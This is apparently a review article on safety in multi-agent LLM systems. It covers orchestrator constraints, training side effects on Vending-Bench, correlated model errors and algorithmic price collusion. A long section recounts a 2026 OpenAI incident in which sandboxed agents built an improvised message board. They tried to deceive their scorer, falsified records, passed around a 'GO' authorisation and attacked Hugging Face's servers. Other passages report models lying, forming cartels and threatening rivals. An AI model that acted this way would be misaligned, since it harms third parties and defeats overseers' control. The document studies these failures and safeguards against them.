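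Removing agents can save time. With GPT-3.5, GUARDIAN took 19 seconds to answer a general-knowledge question, compared with 29 for ordinary debate, but it was about five seconds slower on mathematics. Its accuracy on mathematics fell from 55% with three agents to 46% with seven, although Zhou and colleagues describe its performance as consistent across that range. Over the same increase in group size, the accuracy of a simpler version that ignored earlier rounds rose from 50% to 53%.

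### Constraining the orchestrator

An orchestrator can do more damage than a worker, so it makes sense to restrict what it may send. *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate, 2026) tested such restrictions on a coordinator that tried to persuade 30 agents to cooperate. Unlike the orchestrator of the heat-pump report, this coordinator did not assign tasks.

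The agents played a game with their neighbours in a network. Two agents that cooperated got 3 points each, and two that didn't got 1 each. If only one cooperated, it got nothing and the other got 5. Every five rounds, the coordinator sent a message to a fifth of the agents. The chance that an agent then cooperated was

$$p = p_{\text{base}} + s(1-r)$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ depends on the agent's personality and experience, $s$ is how far an LLM playing the agent judged that the message moved it (from −0.3 to 0.3), and $r$ is its resistance to persuasion. For example, an agent with a base of 0.30 and a resistance of 0.3 would rise to 0.44 after a message with $s = 0.2$. It would fall to 0.16 if it found the message manipulative and $s$ was −0.2.

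De Curtò and colleagues added manipulative drafts to the pool from which the coordinator chose. Hard rules excluded appeals to fear, very intense messages, and exaggerated or misleading claims in one condition, while another condition had no rules.

The rules did not detectably reduce cooperation, which was 30.0% with them and 27.7% without them in the main experiment, and averaged 27.5% and 25.7% over five repeats. These differences are well within chance. Adding a scoring rule to choose among the permitted drafts made no detectable difference, so the safeguards' effect came entirely from the hard rules.

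But the rules may have reduced cooperation so little because manipulation didn't work on these agents, which often reacted against it. De Curtò and colleagues also ran the experiment with simpler simulated agents that could not recognise manipulation. Those agents cooperated 92% of the time without the rules and 73% with them. An honest coordinator therefore got less cooperation when dishonesty would have worked, a loss most operators should be willing to accept.

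The main score in the study makes the rules look better than this. It multiplies cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness, and integrity is zero whenever the coordinator uses misleading claims. The unconstrained coordinator kept choosing misleading drafts, so its score was zero however well the agents cooperated. When De Curtò and colleagues left integrity out of the score, the advantage of the rules disappeared.

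A more practical problem is that the filter relied on a label attached to each draft, which described its claims as factual, exaggerated or misleading, and did not have to assess the claims itself. This is partly why it takes less than a millionth of a second. A real orchestrator that misread its client's request would presumably label its instructions as factual, so these rules would have passed the false claims that spread from the hub in Xie and colleagues' experiment unless something else had checked them first.

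### When resistance to others becomes misconduct

A defence trained into a model can change how it behaves when nobody is attacking it. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business, and in the Arena version several models compete. Anderson reports that Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in the Arena after Anthropic trained it to resist adversarial agents.

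Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 makes the narrower claim that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, with a focus on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. The passage concerns Vending-Bench 2 rather than the Arena and doesn't mention cartels. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. The new model did not show the same misconduct, but scammers fooled it more often and it got worse deals from other agents.

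*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* gives some idea of the cost. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and in one run Opus 4.8 paid over $9,000 for a "membership". The missing training probably doesn't explain all of its poor results. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run, and these problems have little to do with hostile agents.

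Anthropic's diagnosis that the training was to blame deserves some weight because the company can inspect its own training, but the passage gives no figures for the effect, and the two models differ in other ways. Later models make the cause harder to identify. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Andon Labs compares its conduct to that of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 then set a record on Vending-Bench while inventing supplier bids and breaking truces. Similar training may have returned, or a model that gets good enough at business may find these tactics without it.

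Either way, it seems hard to train an agent to stand up to a cheating supplier without also making it more willing to cheat. This side effect is more worrying than the security tax, because an operator will probably notice if an agent refuses too many harmless requests, but may think an agent that cheats other companies is doing well.

Safeguards outside the model can fail, but they may avoid some of this because they don't teach the model to distrust or outwit everyone it meets. Opus 4.8 was also less robust than Opus 4.7 against prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that an agent reads). *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary, gives the removal of the training as the likely cause. But Anthropic reports that its safeguards closed the gap between the models in practice.

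### Testing the design choices together

Most of this evidence comes from experiments that varied the guardrail but kept the rest of the group much the same. In those that also varied the group, the guardrail's performance changed with it. Against the same kind of persuasive claim, Xie and colleagues' Speed setting kept 97% of outputs clean on AutoGen but only 58% on LangGraph. GUARDIAN's accuracy on mathematics was 52% when each agent could receive messages from a quarter of the others and 57% when it could receive them from three-quarters. Neither study varied the kind of information agents shared, such as conclusions alone or conclusions with evidence.

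*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* comes closer to a joint test. It compares 13 arrangements of agents working in browsers, on desktops and on code, and measures both task performance and resistance to attacks. It also separates attacks that agents refuse at the planning stage from those stopped during execution. This is useful because an arrangement could owe its apparent safety to a planner that refuses often, and would then lose that protection with a different planner.

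Safety tests of multi-agent systems are still unusual. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2026) observe in *TAMAS* that existing safety benchmarks mostly test single agents. Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation as one of the gaps that must be filled for their recommended controls to work.

A full comparison would be large but feasible. Testing three topologies (a chain, a hub and peers), three levels of sharing (conclusions, summaries and full evidence) and four guardrail options (none, on each agent, on messages and on the orchestrator) would require 36 combinations. Telling an 80% success rate from a 90% one takes about 200 runs per combination, or 7,200 in all. Running everything with and without a planted false claim doubles that to 14,400. At 30,800 tokens per run, the figure for a usable run with Xie and colleagues' Balanced setting, the total would be about 440 million tokens,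 roughly 16 times what Anthropic's 45 agents used in their search for software flaws.

A smaller experiment could come first, in which one agent holds a true fact that nobody else can confirm and another repeats a false claim. The experimenters would switch each guardrail on and off, once with a hub and once among peers. HiddenBench includes only the agent with the true fact, while Xie and colleagues' tests focus on the false claim. A filter that silenced both agents could therefore do well in those tests and still leave a group on HiddenBench with the wrong answer.

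## The 2026 incident in which isolated OpenAI agents organised themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, with no orchestrator and no approved way to exchange messages. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation.

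OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

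### The first message board

Agents sometimes needed software packages, so OpenAI let them download from an internal store called Artifactory. Agents in different sandboxes used the same store with the same login and could write to it, which made it an unintended shared channel.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in the store asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. They could do this with the login OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a security flaw. By 26 May, agents had used information from these notes to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed an agent using the board.

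A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation called ExploitGym, whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop, so it continued. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked the store offline, and the staff who investigated found that someone had gained administrator control of the store.

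OpenAI rebuilt the store with tighter access, which also deleted the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the deletion as a side effect. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. The rebuild had removed the old messages and some of the agents' access, but it couldn't change the model that most of them ran on. This was an internal research model, never intended for release, that OpenAI had trained while the first board was active.

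### Impossible tasks and a mistaken belief

In ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without its usual cybersecurity safeguards in order to measure what the models could do.

Many of the tasks are impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had never found the right answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Both figures can be right, because a model may sometimes have found a flag by another route. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the new board, 93% came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

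$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

The agent that started the main board, PHASEONE10841, had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the public paper about ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They therefore looked for a general way to deceive the scorer. This gave agents working on different tasks a common objective, since one successful method would help them all.

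OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days on a problem that didn't exist, and OpenAI notes that none of this work improved their scores.

The agents made the same mistake partly because they relied on the same paper, but they also passed it to one another. PHASEONE10841, for example, included it in its messages to a newcomer. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so the agents on the board had no easy way to learn of a score that would have corrected the error.

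Apart from this, the agents shared information well. Wijk and colleagues counted about 37,000 messages offering information or ideas and about 19,000 containing requests. The agents may have done better than those in hidden-profile experiments because they knew what they were missing and could ask for it.

### A hierarchy without a designer

About ten hours after the main board opened, an agent introduced itself as PHASEONE-big (OpenAI redacted part of the actual name). It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and PHASEONE-big began assigning work to other agents because it saw "too many duplicate efforts".

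While PHASEONE-big was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE-big. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%, but even the low end would be about 200 agents.

In one project, PHASEONE-big put other agents in charge of finding out how the scorer ran and told them to recruit agents that had almost used up their budgets. The recruits ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks. About half a dozen agents gave technical help to one recruit that looked especially promising, and it sent back part of the information.

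No software enforced any of this. PHASEONE-big may have had more influence than the equally powerless chief executive in Anthropic's game experiment because it offered to coordinate work that the others already wanted done. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, so the agents on the board looked more like peers with several temporary coordinators than workers under a single one.

The agents also made rules to avoid interfering with one another. An agent could own a piece of shared work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. Once, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, because only the owner was supposed to write to it. The teammate looked up what the team had done in a similar case and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so it replaced the file, and the owner later thanked it.

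At other times the rules failed. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent. Another complained that a group of agents was blocking its work and ignoring its requests to pause.

On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began adding digital signatures to their messages. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature could prove that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any right to give orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

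### Risking a task for the group

Agents that ran dangerous experiments on themselves often described this as helping their "peers" or "the collective". When one agent tried to delay an experiment it had agreed to, another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would "save hundreds". The first agent appears to have gone ahead. In another experiment, a volunteer's run ended immediately, and other agents warned everyone not to repeat the test.

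These sacrifices are often smaller than they seem. Many volunteers had already seen the flag in a way they thought the scorer would penalise, so they expected to fail anyway. An agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run partly because it thought its chances were "already near zero". The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its attempt just before submitting because it decided the risk to its task was too high.

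A lone agent learns nothing from an experiment that ends its run, but a group can learn from it if the result reaches the others. Agents that ended their runs this way therefore gave the group an ability that no member had, even when they gave up little. Wijk and colleagues think the agents using the board achieved things together that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. The incident is among the best evidence for the view that interaction creates new risks, and no experimenter had assigned the agents their roles.

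### How the attack spread

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and another agent reproduced the method and shared it.

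Participation then rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% of the 533 agents active at the peak. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
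|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| See what they could find | 44 |
| Do work that another agent assigned | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Help peers or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications in detail, but the differences are large. Obedience and loyalty seem to have mattered less than the hope of passing the test. The board probably contributed to the attack mainly by letting hundreds of agents with the same problem learn that someone had found a promising place to look, and how to get in.

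Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead without asking whether the sender had the authority to approve the action.

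Agents could also restrain each other. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied. A few agents refused to join the attack. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

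Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents continued and downloaded the four code repositories the next day. The credentials and methods on the board stayed available after the coordinators stopped.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Meanwhile, agents were breaking further into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July. On 20 July it connected its agents to the attack, and it announced this the following day. It reports no effect on customer data.

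### Why the agents behaved this way

The desire for reward is the explanation with the most direct evidence. During training, OpenAI sometimes rewarded models for cheating. For example, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI also found that, over a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly tried to probe their surroundings in ways they shouldn't. However, the pursuit of reward doesn't easily explain why agents helped one another to their own detriment, except where they had already given up on their own scores.

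OpenAI also blames the models' persistence. They rarely gave up, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to participate in the board. But an agent that runs for days also has more time to come across the board, so these figures don't show whether persistence or the extra time led agents to participate.

Training to work in groups could explain the cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to start subagents and exchange messages with them through an approved tool. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool improvised other channels, and OpenAI believes they were generalising from their training with the tool. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The explanation also fits the way agents on the board accepted assignments from strangers, as a subagent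 would from its orchestrator. Wijk and colleagues heard a similar explanation from a researcher but did not investigate it. A better test would compare the model with one trained the same way but without the group tasks.

The agents on the board were also far from a random sample. Anderson cautions that many were already looking for ways to cheat when they found it. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of the total and the 700 attackers were 3.5%. The figure of over 90% therefore describes how agents already on the board behaved when they had an opportunity, and doesn't show that a message board would turn nine in ten ordinary agents into attackers.

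Selection can explain much of the willingness to attack, but not the assignments, the vetoes or the experiments done for others. Placing randomly chosen agents on a copy of the board would help show how much the board itself changed the agents.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a possible parallel in July 2026, when agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that some agents left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. CPO Magazine's *AI Agents Turn to Hacking and Deception in AISI Security Tests* describes an agent that left detailed instructions to recruit others. Such traces could let separate runs coordinate, as OpenAI's first notes did, but only if later agents act on them.

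### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have worked?

OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its products would have detected the conduct as unsafe. It bases this on tests it ran after the incident:

- Its filters for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses.
- With the software and system prompt used in its products, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall to less than 1% of its previous level.
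- A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

OpenAI calls the last two results preliminary. They make the claim plausible, since many of the harmful actions were visible in a single agent's transcript, unlike the harms built from harmless parts that a check on one agent can miss. But a hundredfold reduction for each agent may not be enough for a very large group. If 3.5% of 20,000 agents would attack without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction leaves 0.035%, or an average of seven attackers. If the agents act independently, the chance of at least one is

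$$1 - (1-0.00035)^{20{,}000} \approx 99.9\%$$

One attacker can do a lot of damage if it posts credentials that other agents can use. But the safeguards would also make those agents less willing to use them, so an attack on the scale of July's would still be much less likely.

OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This result may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods with hindsight from the investigation. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June staff let the evaluation continue even though they knew that agents were using an improvised message board.

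### What the outside review could not check

Wijk and colleagues could not test these claims. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded from their investigation the effectiveness of its safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and the planned remedies. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not study the first board in May or most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. They could not run the internal model. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say their report discloses any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

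By the end, the investigators had fairly complete data on the main board. They picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to agents in their transcripts. During their second visit, the transcripts they had covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and they did not discover that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records until OpenAI provided more transcripts. They eventually found falsification in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small tests, but they could have missed subtler ones.

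The analysis itself is a bigger concern. There was far too much material to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the group look better coordinated than it was, and they can't rule out deliberate deception. The broad sequence of events is better supported than the counts of motives or the stories about self-sacrifice, because OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's records also back it up.

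### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the environment where the agents ran, and locked away the internal model. For high-risk work, it now requires two separate layers of network isolation, so that a failure in one layer doesn't let agents out. It also requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have tools during training or evaluation.

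For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under a rule like this, staff might have stopped the evaluation in response to the ambiguous evidence of 27 June.

OpenAI is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those that arrive through unverified channels. An agent trained this way might have ignored the "GO" message. This training is narrower than teaching an agent to resist everyone it meets, because the agent can still use a fact from a peer without accepting the peer's orders. Anthropic thinks the broader training contributed to misconduct in one of its models. But only about a quarter of the agents in the table joined because of an assignment, and an agent that rejected every order could still have read the stolen credentials on the board and used them.

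Another of OpenAI's remedies may therefore matter more: rewarding models for recognising a broken or impossible task and then asking for clarification or stopping. This deals with the problem that brought most agents to the board. Removing impossible tasks would also help, but OpenAI acknowledges it can't easily guarantee that every problem in a large training run has an intended solution.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluation, which the company tested by having its strongest models try to break them. OpenAI reports that these models found ways to communicate across isolated tasks, among other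 things, so agents were still hard to separate even when that was the aim.

By November, OpenAI had also introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the safeguards OpenAI announced on 18 November: training runs offline, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

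The automatic stop would not have caught the first notes in May, which agents exchanged without reaching the internet. Catching a board like that depends on monitoring agents' reasoning and on someone ordering a stop. Outsiders may soon be able to judge how well this works, because OpenAI has assigned METR and three other organisations to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

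## Whether similar agents fail or collude together, and whether rules between them help

The agents in the July incident shared a mistaken belief about their scorer partly because most of them ran on the same model and relied on the same paper. Agents this similar can make the same mistake even if they never communicate.

Suppose five agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

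$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 5.8\%$$

If the five agents are certain to give the same answer in half of all cases and err independently in the other half, each agent is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is now wrong about 12.9% of the time ($0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 5.8\%$). Adding voters wouldn't help much. If all errors were independent, a large enough group would almost never be wrong, but here the error rate can't fall below 10%.

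The correlation between any two agents' errors in this example is 0.5, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula to convert $n$ voters with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The five agents' votes contain about as much statistical evidence as the votes of 1.7 independent agents. This number doesn't predict how often the majority is right.

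### Different models, similar mistakes

Language models tend to make the same errors, so mixing models from different companies may make their errors less independent than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guesses, and 42% among 349 models on another, compared with 13%.

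Having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. The equivalent figure on the second was 5 points. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, because accurate models will give the same correct answer even when the key marks it wrong.

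Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42 on average) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

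Pairs of a leading model and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones therefore doubled the number of independent judges the group was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed group's majority was right less often (91.5%) than the majority of the three leading models from different companies (93.3%). On a second set of questions, where the leading models were only slightly better than the small ones, the mixed group did best, so independence seems worth having if it doesn't reduce accuracy too much.

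Correlations between pairs of agents can also understate how often a whole group fails. For example, consider two groups of three agents, where each agent is wrong half the time. In the first group, either all three agents are wrong or exactly one is. In the second, either none is wrong or exactly two are. Each group has four possible outcomes, all equally likely. The correlation between any two agents' errors is zero in both groups, but all three agents fail together a quarter of the time in the first and never in the second.

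Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with about 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Neither a vote among these models nor a program that picks one model's answer could therefore be right on more than 94.8% of the problems. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

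A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model, even when at least one of them has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

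*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and compares it with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But forecasters can make the same errors without having a flaw in common. If two good forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by 70 percentage points.

Mixing models helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as independent errors would have. The gain depended heavily on which models they combined. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the model it was compared against. Pairing a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with a decisive one worked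 better. These results suggest that operators should choose a checker by testing candidates on questions with known answers and counting the errors each shares with the agents it will check, rather than by developer.

### Making the same choice at the same time

Besides making the same mistakes, similar agents can make choices that are each sensible but cause trouble together. Of 30 Anthropic agents, 18 gave a branch of code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to make impressive things, over half the agents built either ray tracers (programs that draw images by simulating light) or compilers that can compile themselves. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

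Agreement is useful when agents need to match, as in the naming game that produced collective bias, but it causes trouble when they need to spread out. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Asking often helps an agent get a slot if the others ask rarely, but it clogs the system if every agent does it.

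*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), in which LLM agents overloaded a shared resource more often than agents that chose at random, explains the effect with a formula. If $N$ agents each use the resource with probability $p$, and their choices have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the total demand $A$ is

$$\text{Var}(A) = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

Suppose 100 agents each have a 50% chance of using a service that can handle 60 of them. If they choose independently, demand averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5 and exceeds 60 about 2% of the time. If their choices have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, average demand is still 50, but the standard deviation rises to 16.5 and the service overloads about a quarter of the time.

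According to *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared message links agents' otherwise separate decisions when many of them interpret it the same way. A traffic warning that would help one driver could then leave a good road empty if many agents follow it.

Some of these failures have simple fixes. If each of the 30 agents had added a random six-digit number to its branch name, the chance that at least two names matched would have been about 0.04%. Random delays could spread out requests to a queue. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on protocols, which would depend on their willingness to cooperate. In a market, though, such a forum could help sellers collude at buyers' expense.

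### Sellers that keep prices high

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. The agents saw both firms' past prices and their own sales and profits, and kept notes from round to round, but could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the rival.

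In this market, each unit costs the seller 1. Competing firms would charge about 1.47, the price at which neither gains by changing only its own, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93. With GPT-4, prices quickly settled above the competitive level. They were higher when the prompt repeated that the agent should protect profitability than when it mentioned that undercutting a rival sells more. Agents given the profitability prompt also knew that lower prices increase sales, so a gap in their knowledge doesn't fully explain their higher prices.

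The agents' notes sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, and fell by 0.038 when the sentence was about undercutting instead. These effects are small compared with a monopolist's markup of about 0.93, but they suggest the notes influenced the agents' behaviour. Fish and colleagues later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

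Anthropic placed three to eight AI agents in a pricing game as sellers with the same wholesale cost and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

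The agreement on minimum prices is clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers with the same costs and the same product would also charge about the same. The price level would be better evidence, but Anthropic does not report it for the games without a channel. Still, Fish and colleagues' result makes collusion through public prices plausible.

Whether agents keep prices high also depends on what they see and how they set prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where buyers all choose the cheaper of two identical products, so competition should push prices close to cost. Pairs of agents that saw the full price history and set one price each round could keep prices high. Pairs that saw summaries and only occasionally updated a probability distribution over prices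 moved towards the competitive level. An auditor who examined only the model and its prompt could miss this difference.

### Which differences break collusion

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how differences between sellers affect collusion. The experiments used versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and varied how far ahead the sellers planned, what data they saw, and how many there were.

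| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

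Collusion weakened when agents had different goals or information, but barely weakened when their models differed in size. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Collusion also depends on being able to detect and punish a rival that cuts its price, which is harder without good data on that rival.

Sharing information can help agents solve a hidden-profile problem, but it can also help sellers exploit their customers. It makes more sense for an operator to base access on whether it wants a particular set of agents to coordinate than to give all agents the same access.

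### Written rules and enforced rules

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written ban on collusion with one enforced by software. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, with two firms that each made two products. In a similar market, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had found that the agents tended to divide the products between them, so each firm faced less competition.

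Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured this by tracking how far each firm specialised and how concentrated the market for each product was. They calculated concentration as the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 if two firms split a market equally and 0.82 if they split it 90/10. They classed a run as severe collusion if, for instance, concentration was more than 80% above the level expected from competing firms.

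The software monitored output for signs of collusion, such as a firm concentrating on one product. It first warned the firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, depending on its record, and could eventually suspend it from the market. A firm could earn relief by competing again. Both firms also received notices about the monitoring and their current status.

| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
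|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Enforced rules | 5.6% | 24.4% |

With 90 runs per row, the small improvement from the written ban could easily be due to chance. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it. The enforced rules reduced average collusion for all six combinations of models tested. Three of those combinations paired models from different companies, and without rules these pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

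A fine deters a purely self-interested firm if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

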